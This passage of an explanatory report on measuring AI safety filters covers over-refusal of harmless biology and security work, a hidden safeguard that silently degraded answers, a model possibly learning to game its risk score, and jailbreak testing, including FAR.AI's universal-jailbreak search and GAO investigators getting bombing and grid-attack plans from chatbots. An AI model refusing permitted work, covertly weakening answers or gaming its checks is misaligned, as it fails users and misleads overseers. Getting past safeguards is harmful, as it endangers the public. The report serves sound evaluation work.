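Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of 10 million exchanges, leaving 9.9 million unflagged. Reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged exchanges, or about 9,900, could still be harmful. If reviewers also confirmed 200 harmful exchanges among the flagged ones, the filter may have caught anywhere from about 2% to all of the harmful exchanges. To lower the bound to 100 misses, reviewers would have to read 297,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful.

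The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful exchange they read. If they spot only 80% of them, 9,900 becomes about 12,400. When a model does the grading, having people check every exchange it flags as harmful removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful exchanges it misses.

One improvement is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the exchanges into bands by classifier score, samples at random within each band, and weights the results by band size. With a two-stage filter, the exchanges that the first stage flagged and the second let through form a natural band.

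*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimate remains valid even when the scores are badly calibrated, because cases are sampled at random within each band. Bad scores only waste effort. Pinterest uses a continuous version, in which a post's chance of selection depends on its views and risk score but is never zero.

The bound, however, becomes looser. Suppose the 500,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges form one band and the other 9.4 million form a second. The auditor does 2,000 of the 3,000 reviews in the first band and 1,000 in the second, and again finds nothing.

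| Band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Exchanges each review stands for | Most misses in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Low scores | 9,400,000 | 1,000 | 9,400 | 28,200 |

The bound for the high-scoring band is very tight, but the overall bound has risen from 9,900 to 28,200 because all the missed harm might be in the thinly sampled band. If the reviews find no harmful exchanges and we make no further assumptions, no way of dividing the 3,000 reviews gives a lower overall bound than sampling each band in proportion to its size. Dobi and colleagues track this loss of precision with Kish's effective sample size, which discounts a sample for unequal weights. Here the 3,000 reviews have an effective sample size of about 1,100.

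Stratification helps an auditor who trusts the score a little. If low-scoring exchanges are at most a tenth as likely to be harmful as high-scoring ones, the same 3,000 clean reviews give an upper bound of about 2,100 misses. That assumption may be reasonable for careless misuse, but it is much less so for jailbreaks, which often succeed by making a harmful exchange look innocent to the classifier. An auditor should therefore report the bound with and without the assumption, and shouldn't exclude any traffic from review based on the developer's own score.

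### Catching falsified or miscoded records

The same arithmetic applies to the records themselves. Now let $f$ be the share of records that are faulty, whether because someone falsified them or because someone coded them wrongly. If an auditor checks $n$ records at random and would recognise any fault, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the auditor needs to check 59 records if 5% are faulty, 299 if 1% are, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. These numbers barely depend on the total number of records unless the file is small. In a file of 200 records with ten faulty ones, checking 51 is enough.

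An auditor's chance of finding errors depends on which pile the sample comes from and who draws it. If the developer in the last example had coded 2,500 wrong blocks as correct, they would make up only 0.025% of the 10 million exchanges, and a sample of 299 records from the full log would have about a 7% chance of including one. They would make up 2.5% of the 100,000 flagged exchanges, so a sample of 119 records from that pile would have a 95% chance. But if the developer had removed those blocks from the flagged pile, no sample from it would reveal them.

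An auditor who finds one miscoded record among 299 also can't tell without investigating whether it was a typing error or part of a pattern.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size but still happen regularly among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from near misses. A model that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying if someone asks again. A tester who measures this chance for each request can tell how close the model came to failing, even if it refused every time.

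The method looks at how the worst request in a test gets worse as the test grows. For each request with a probability $P$ of a harmful answer, it computes a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln P)$. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it:

$$\ln(\text{share above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The tester can set the share to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$ to get the score expected for the worst of $n$ requests, $-(\ln n+b)/a$, and then convert that score back into a probability.

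Suppose one request in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The worst request in a million would then have about a 6.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.01% for the worst in the test of 1,000.

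Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, the "harmful answer" was one fixed sentence, whose probability they could read directly from the model. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of that answer among up to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety decision, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

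The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as real use and include the kinds of request that turn out worst. It also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, which breaks the first assumption. They did not check any forecast at the scale of billions of requests.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that this can happen when harmful prompts are very rare. If one prompt in a hundred million reliably breaks a model, a test of a million prompts will probably include none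 of that kind, while ten billion real requests will include about a hundred. A line fitted to results on common prompts can't predict results on rare ones that have little to do with them, such as new jailbreaks.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. However, only a developer can train the model this way, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

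Tiny probabilities are also hard to measure. By the rule of three, 10,000 refusals of one prompt show only that the model complies less than 0.03% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful prompts, without jailbreaks. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.

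They then found a way to estimate such rates that needs fewer samples, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it misbehave more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's chance of writing it divided by the altered model's chance. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a case. With about 500 samples, the method can estimate a rate near one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so testers with an ordinary account can only ask the same question thousands of times, and the developer may well suspend the account before they finish.

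## Checking false-positive and trigger rates from ordinary accounts

Ordinary accounts are much better suited to finding false positives. Anyone can write harmless requests without breaking any rules, and a block on a question about cholesterol is easy to recognise as a mistake. But the tester chooses the requests, while a developer's published rate depends on what all of its users ask. Outsiders can measure how often a filter blocks a particular kind of request. To calculate an overall rate, they would also have to know how common each kind is.

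### Testing harmless requests

A basic test has five steps.

1. Collect harmless requests from several fields and kinds of user, such as patients, nurses, biology students, virologists, web developers and security engineers. Requests from people's real work are best, because ones written to sound alarming will exaggerate the false-positive rate.
2. Fix the grading rule before sending anything. Specialists who haven't seen any results decide which requests are harmless, and which of those fall within topics that the developer openly restricts.
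3. Send each request several times from several types of account, in random order and in a new conversation each time.
4. Record the date, the product, the answer, the model that wrote it, and any notice or reason code.
5. Report a separate rate for each field, with the number of requests and an interval.

The specialists have to make both judgements because developers block some harmless requests on purpose. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it said that users should see far fewer fallbacks on lab results, symptoms and educational questions, but that virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger the filter. A block on a cholesterol question should therefore be counted in a separate rate from a block on a harmless virology question.

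Sending requests in random order matters because some developers tighten their checks on an account after a run of risky-looking requests. Repeating a request shows whether it always gets the same treatment, but 100 requests sent five times each are closer to 100 independent cases than to 500.

The same request can also get different results for different users, because the filters check each user's memory, files and connected services as well as the request itself, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A tester should therefore send each request from an empty account and again from one set up like a working biologist's or engineer's.

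Testing with single questions isn't enough either. In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, the biology software company LatchBio tested a later version of the model on data-analysis tasks. On several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median such case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and run four commands.

Testers who plan to repeat the exercise should save some of their requests for the later round. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the company keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. The company could therefore correct false positives on the requests already tested without correcting them on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests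 on Fable 5 under this policy.

### Telling a filter's block from the model's refusal

A trigger rate measures how often the filters act, so a tester has to separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals. This is fairly easy on Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns the stop code "refusal", usually with a category such as cyber, biology or frontier model development. The answer is empty or breaks off partway. If the model itself declines, the API should return ordinary text with a normal stop code, so someone has to read the answers to find these refusals. Software that checks only for errors will miss the filter blocks, because the server reports blocked requests as successful.

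Automatic fallback makes triggers harder to count. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the API can send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers contain no fallback marker, though the usage record still shows which model wrote them. Counting markers therefore misses some of the affected answers, while counting the weaker model's answers overstates the number of triggers. The simplest method is to leave fallback off and record the raw blocks.

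The Claude apps label answers that come from a fallback model. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch between models in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### The Fable 5 launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company said that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Citing "early data", it also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Since it published that second figure on launch day, the sessions presumably came from before the public release, when the users may have been quite different.

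Users began complaining almost at once, and *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collects several of their complaints. An immunologist wrote that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. Another user couldn't get help with a security architect's résumé. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched models on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

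Famulare's report is the most useful because he looked for the cause. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives a second-hand account of it. The filter fired on "hello" in six consecutive sessions. Famulare concluded that it was reacting to the text Claude Code sends with every request, which is much longer than the greeting and includes the names of connected tools. One of his tools had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name. This fits Anthropic's statement that the filters check everything the model reads.

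None of this contradicts the 5% figure, because triggers can be rare overall and still affect the same people nearly every time. Claburn wrote that it was unclear whether the real false-positive rate was above or below 5%, since Anthropic didn't immediately reply to a request to quantify refusals. But if Anthropic's figure is right, wrong triggers can affect at most 5% of sessions.

The complaints don't show how common the errors were. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If a million of them tried Fable 5 once and the filter wrongly interrupted 1% of those sessions, 10,000 people would have had reason to complain. If only 50,000 had tried it, the same number of wrongly interrupted sessions would be a rate of 20%. People also post the most absurd blocks, copy one another's examples, and rarely mention the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Famulare's result of six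 out of six has a denominator, which is unusual, but it describes only one account.

Individual examples also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a test in which Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model the day after the launch, then answered it normally a day later. Anthropic might have changed the filter in between, or the filter might treat the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Repeating the question several times on each day would have helped distinguish these explanations.

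### What the average hides

The table shows how an average under 5% could arise. All of its inputs are invented.

| Type of session | Share of sessions | Share with a trigger | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 2% | 90% | 1.80 points |
| Computer security | 1.5% | 70% | 1.05 points |
| Other software work | 40% | 2% | 0.80 points |
| Everything else | 56.5% | 0.5% | 0.28 points |
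| All sessions | 100% | 3.9% | 3.9 points |

Biologists here lose the better model in nine sessions out of ten, and security engineers in seven out of ten. The two groups together account for 3.5% of sessions but nearly three quarters of the triggers. The high rate for biology is realistic, since Anthropic said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. It also tells people who use Fable 5 for routine security work to expect high fallback rates.

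The average also counts every affected session equally. In the apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back, so one trigger near the start can affect every later response.

The average trigger rate can even fall because the filter has driven people away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If half of the biology sessions in the table went to a competitor, the overall trigger rate would fall from 3.9% to 3.1% with no change to the filter.

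Anthropic's reason for charging for some blocked requests has a similar problem. The company says its false-positive *rates* are lowest in those categories, but its developer documentation instead cites low *volumes* of false positives. For biology, one of the categories, the volume could be low because few people ask about it, even if the filter wrongly blocks a large share of their requests.

### The hidden safeguard

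Outsiders could see when the biology and security filters acted, but not when the safeguard against frontier model development did. The estimate given earlier, that this safeguard would affect around 0.03% of traffic, was a launch-day forecast from the original system card, which Claburn quotes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes the visible safeguard that replaced the original and no longer gives the estimate.

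The hidden version made answers deliberately less useful through methods such as changing the request before the model read it, shifting the model's internal activations, or applying a small set of extra trained weights. The user received an answer that looked ordinary, with no notice, label or stop code to count.

A determined tester could have compared Fable 5's answers about building training systems with its answers to equally hard questions in other fields. A large gap might have shown that something was wrong, but not which answers the safeguard had weakened, because models also give bad answers for other reasons. Random testing would have found too few cases to be useful, since at a rate of 0.03%, 10,000 typical requests would have included about three affected ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, notes that many people confidently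 claimed the true rate was much higher. They couldn't prove this, nor could users disprove it.

Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. It hid the restriction so that it could keep it narrow and release it quickly. The LessWrong review makes the same argument in more detail. If the switch is visible, attackers can see exactly when they have triggered the filter and keep rewording their requests until they get past it, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to compensate. The reviewer still thinks hiding it was a bad mistake, and that visible switches in ten times as many cases would do less damage than leaving every user to wonder whether a weak answer was sabotage.

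The argument about attackers is plausible, but the signal that lets an attacker map a filter also lets an outsider measure its false positives. A developer that removes the signal is asking the public to accept its false-positive rate on trust.

Anthropic announced its reversal the day after launch. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that after the change users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers, but gave no estimate of how many. API customers can now count these blocks, because they have their own reason code. However, customers can't use these counts to check the old 0.03% figure, because the visible filter probably covers more requests.

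### The August change to the biology filter

Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the filter's rules to allow specific benign uses, consulted experts, and retrained the filter. It also checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the new filter misses more harmful requests.

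The 85% figure is almost no help in judging whether the new filter still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old filter caused 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them on harmful requests. If the new filter causes 1,500 and still catches all 20, fallbacks have fallen by 85.0%. If it misses all 20 but otherwise behaves the same, it causes 1,480, a fall of 85.2%.

Anthropic could answer the question by running both filters on the same month of its own traffic and having specialists grade a random sample of the exchanges that the old filter would have blocked and the new one would allow. Any harm that the old filter caught and the new one misses must be in that group. Because ordinary traffic contains few serious attackers, the company should also run both filters on the same unpublished set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish how many each filter misses. If the new filter missed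 more, that would be direct evidence that the change had let more harm through.

Outsiders with ordinary accounts can more easily check whether harmless requests now get through. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1, which came out after the change, still refused many biology tasks, including benign ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim, because LatchBio's professional work is much closer than everyday health questions to what the filter still covers.

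In September, Axios reported Anthropic's further claim that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Outsiders can roughly check this claim by comparing two runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks. In Anthropic's own run in June, 20.9% of trials with Fable 5 hit a safety refusal. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent evaluator Vals AI, reports fallbacks in 23 of 267 trials, or 8.6%, which is 59% lower. The match may be partly luck, since the model version had changed and the test setups may have differed, but it is mild evidence for Anthropic's claim.

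### An accidental measurement

Vals AI also produced one of the clearest outside measurements of Fable 5's original filters while trying to measure the model's ability. It ran GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science questions, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the combined score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

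These scores imply a trigger rate between 37.6% and 44.4%. The drop of 37.6 percentage points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so the filters blocked at least that share of the questions. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so the filters blocked at most the remaining 44.4%.

Answering an exam question in biology or chemistry does little harm, so nearly all of these blocks were false positives by ordinary standards. Most of them probably weren't by Anthropic's standards, because it had decided to block most biology and chemistry at launch. The result is good evidence that the filters were extremely broad in these subjects, but it doesn't measure how often they interrupted a typical user or how much harm they prevented.

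Vals AI's other results show that the effect of refusals on scores depends heavily on the questions. On its overall index of economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effects on other tests of the June version fell in between.

| Test | Share of tasks with a refusal or fallback |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten varied tests | About 8% |
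| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench, programming tasks | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 37.6% to 44.4% |

These are snapshots of a system that changed several times. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that Fable 5 returned after the export-control suspension with a new classifier that could cause further false positives. The biology change followed in August and reached the Claude apps before some of the cloud services that sell the model.

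### Working around the unknown mix of traffic

None of the rates in the table can confirm or refute "less than 5% of sessions", because benchmark designers don't choose questions in the proportions that users do. Reweighting is the usual statistical remedy. If $w_k$ is the share of sessions in field $k$ and $t_k$ is the trigger rate that testers measured there, the overall rate is

$$T=\sum_k w_k t_k$$

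Outsiders can measure each $t_k$, but only the developer knows the weights $w_k$. Anthropic could publish its weights without exposing anyone's conversations. Its system card describes Clio, a tool that extracts aggregate statistics from real use while protecting privacy, and refers to earlier Clio reports on what people discuss on Claude.ai. Those reports might provide rough weights, but they would be less reliable for Fable 5, which is more expensive and probably attracts more specialists.

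Even without weights, testers can use the formula to set limits. If they find triggers in 90% of biology sessions, the overall rate can be below 5% only if biology accounts for less than 5.6% of sessions. An organisation can also use its own weights. With the invented trigger rates from the earlier table, a research institute with 20% of its sessions in biology and chemistry, 2% in security, 30% in other software and 48% elsewhere should expect triggers in about 20% of sessions. This estimate is more useful to a buyer than the global average. But the categories have to be narrow enough, because a rate measured on virology would badly mislead a hospital that mostly asks about lab results.

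Public over-refusal test sets avoid the problem of weights by giving every model the same harmless prompts. A well-known one, *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024), has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Such sets are good for comparing models, but developers can train on them, and even a perfect score on 250 prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.2% on similar requests.

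The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. On Anthropic's set of sensitive but benign prompts, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai, according to its system card. Anthropic ran this test with the filters and model switching active and counted the prompts that the model "declined to engage with". A question that Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback presumably didn't count as a refusal. Fallbacks could therefore be frequent even with a refusal rate of 0.01%, so that rate doesn't measure how often users lose the better model.

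Donated logs, such as the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, are closer to real use. But people who know that others may read their conversations probably ask fewer sensitive questions, and old logs don't contain the long automated tasks that people now give to models.

Companies that use the API could more simply publish monthly totals of requests and blocks, without revealing any text. Their records already contain a stop code and usually a category for each block. Totals from a few dozen biology companies would give a better estimate of their field's block rate than even a large collection of screenshots. The estimate would still be somewhat biased, because companies with bad experiences have more reason to take part and the worst affected may have stopped using the model.

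The organisers of a volunteer panel can reduce this bias by recruiting people before they know how the filter will treat them. They would choose members from each field, record every session, including the uneventful ones, and keep counting members who give up on the model. Experts would then judge whether each block was a false positive. With enough members, the panel could estimate false-positive rates for ordinary work in each field quite well, but many sessions from the same few people would add little. To check the developer's overall average, the organisers would still need to know what share of traffic comes from each field.

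## Testing jailbreak resistance from ordinary accounts

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a developer's safeguards by trying to get past them. A single jailbreak that other people can reproduce disproves a claim that nobody can get past the filter, but a failed attempt shows only that the safeguards withstood that much effort from that tester.

If a team attacks a model for 200 hours and finds nothing, the model could still have weaknesses that the same team would find, on average, in less than two working weeks. This rough estimate comes from the rule of three, by which the success rate, if steady, is probably below three per 200 hours, or one every 67 hours. The rate probably isn't steady, because attackers learn as they go and borrow each other's methods.

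Few developers claim that their models resist every jailbreak. One jailbreak doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in a fixed set, or a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak in a given number of hours. Outside testers should therefore decide before they start what result would count against the claim they are checking.

As in tests of harmless requests, testers should repeat any successful jailbreak in new conversations and from a second account, and keep a full record, including every failed attempt. A specialist must then judge whether the answer would help someone do harm, because dangerous-sounding text is often useless. Testers should report the method privately to the developer.

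### Success rates, universal jailbreaks and costs

An attack success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and 2% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. Each attack might work on two requests with one model, while with another, two attacks might work on all 100 requests and the other 98 on none. The success rates are the same, but anyone who learns one of those two attacks can get the second model to help with every request in the test.

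Testers can detect this difference by asking whether a universal jailbreak exists. But they can nearly always find one if they try hard enough, so the question is a poor way to track progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Davies reports that testers broke every system, but that the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. A yes-or-no measure would not show this 42-fold increase.

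The time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak is the most useful measure for judging how many people could find one. It's also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's skill, tools and luck.

### Why success rates from different tests rarely match

Published jailbreak success rates usually come from tests that allow different numbers of attempts, use different requests and grade the answers differently. Any of these differences can affect the result more than the safeguards do.

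Repeated attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one, as Angell and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B.

Results also depend on which requests the tester chooses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used two sets of 180 harmful requests in a large test by FAR.AI, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*. One set contained technical requests that didn't mention a harmful purpose, and the other made the purpose plain. They sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the technical requests at least once and none of the plain ones, so a tester who used only the plain requests would have concluded that it refused everything.

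Graders also differ in what they count as a success. Timm and colleagues counted an answer only if it complied substantially, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Counting every answer except a refusal would give a higher success rate for the same answers.

One way round these problems is to change only the attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that does this. It sends a model a set of harmful requests, then sends them again with widely known jailbreaks applied, and uses the same automated grader both times. The result is the resilience gap:

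$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe rate without attacks}-\text{safe rate under attack}$$

A model that answers safely 95% of the time without attacks and 80% of the time under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades 39 systems on a five-level scale. Under attack, 29 of them dropped one grade and six dropped two.

Readers need both safe rates because an unsafe model can still have a small gap. For example, a model whose safe rate falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only 2 points. The requests also come from a practice set that developers can use while building their models, which may make some models look more resistant than they are. MLCommons considers the grader's error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. It also doesn't name the systems, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

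### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models and named the models. It tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their APIs, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. Each combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tried the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of them. The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI's launch post,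 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Reported cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

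The results depended heavily on the choice of attacks. On Grok 4.5, with the same requests and grader, about 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so there could be around 300,000 such jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures are stronger evidence, because most of the same combinations worked on Grok.

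FAR.AI also fixed every attack in advance. It left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses. These methods are slower and more expensive, but FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test therefore didn't include the attacks most likely to work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The biology results are the hardest to interpret. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. Better filters may explain this. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered, but no plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. The launch post says the $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical report doesn't support this claim.

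Grading errors may also have caused some biology jailbreaks to go uncounted. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found the automated grader had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it misses a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, and would reach the required 75% on the final 72 requests less than one time in ten. The misses may not be random, though, because a strong jailbreak might produce detailed answers that are easier to recognise. Ten expert-chosen combinations also passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the requirement can be met.

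None of the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the hand check was a successful jailbreak, so the check can't show how often the grader misses successes on well-defended models.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is informative because competitors already use defences that stop these attacks. Passing means only that the model resists common attacks that don't adapt. The result also applies only to the configuration tested, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter the month after the test.

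### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the search.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal one. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Confirming a survivor takes 103 attempts in total, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

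$$\text{cost}=c\,[8+s(103-8)]\,N\,r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that survive the first eight requests, $N$ is the average number of combinations the attacker must try, and $r$ is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations survive the first eight requests, and one in 200 is universal. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and spends $70 in total if $r$ is 1. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in every domain except biology, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581.

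The correction $r$ raises the estimated cost when the successful combinations resemble one another. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. That's true in general, but an attacker drawing at random from this pool will succeed equally quickly either way, so the correction overstates that attacker's cost.

If the search finds nothing, $N$ is unknown, so the researchers use the rule of three to set a lower limit on it. The $14,000 figure comes from that limit. It is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend far less.

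The exact limit of $14,200 looks doubtful. Timm and colleagues give the same number for every model and domain with no successes, although the formula depends on the price of an attempt, which varies between models. They also give it for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen and tests every combination in full. Their formula implies that screening makes the search about 13 times cheaper when nearly every combination fails. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the limit for the one who does is only about $1,100.

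The launch post's "hundredfold" gap also compares a simple average for Grok with a limit from the second method for Fable 5. Using the second method for both models gives a gap for chemical weapons of about 140-fold if the limit is $14,200, but only about 11-fold if it is $1,100.

The ranking is much more reliable than the size of the gap. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead at every setting the researchers tried, and the raw counts show the same order. FAR.AI warns that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit. They cover only API charges, not staff time or the cost of replacing banned accounts.

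### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ordinary-looking users could get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help with a complete attack plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the tests, which took place in spring 2026. GAO asked two of the platforms for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

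Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes how the investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised with common ways of getting round safeguards. They planned to stop testing a platform when it produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not. Each platform produced such information in less than 12 working hours.

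GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. To check this, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also located suggested materials and visited suggested sites. They didn't build anything and couldn't verify every step. The plans contained some mistakes, such as proposing a date when the event venue had nothing scheduled.

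This is a far better test of real-world usefulness than an automated grader, but a poor measure of how often such attempts succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once and didn't disclose which platform produced which result. Nobody can use the tests to rank the companies. Still, if such attempts succeeded less than about 47% of the time, the chance of four successes in four attempts would be less than 5%.

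The information GAO obtained wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours. GAO says this would otherwise take weeks or months. The added danger depends on what the same investigators could have done in 12 hours with a search engine.

Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, refusing requests, removing content or suspending accounts, but the investigators still got the information. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and that two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions came from safeguards or errors. An outsider who checked only whether the safeguards triggered would have concluded that every platform passed.

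FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT doesn't conflict with GAO's results. GAO tested earlier models, and its investigators could adapt each message to the previous answer. They also had to get help with only one plan, whereas a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test had to work on three quarters of the requests in a domain.

### Three answers out of 325

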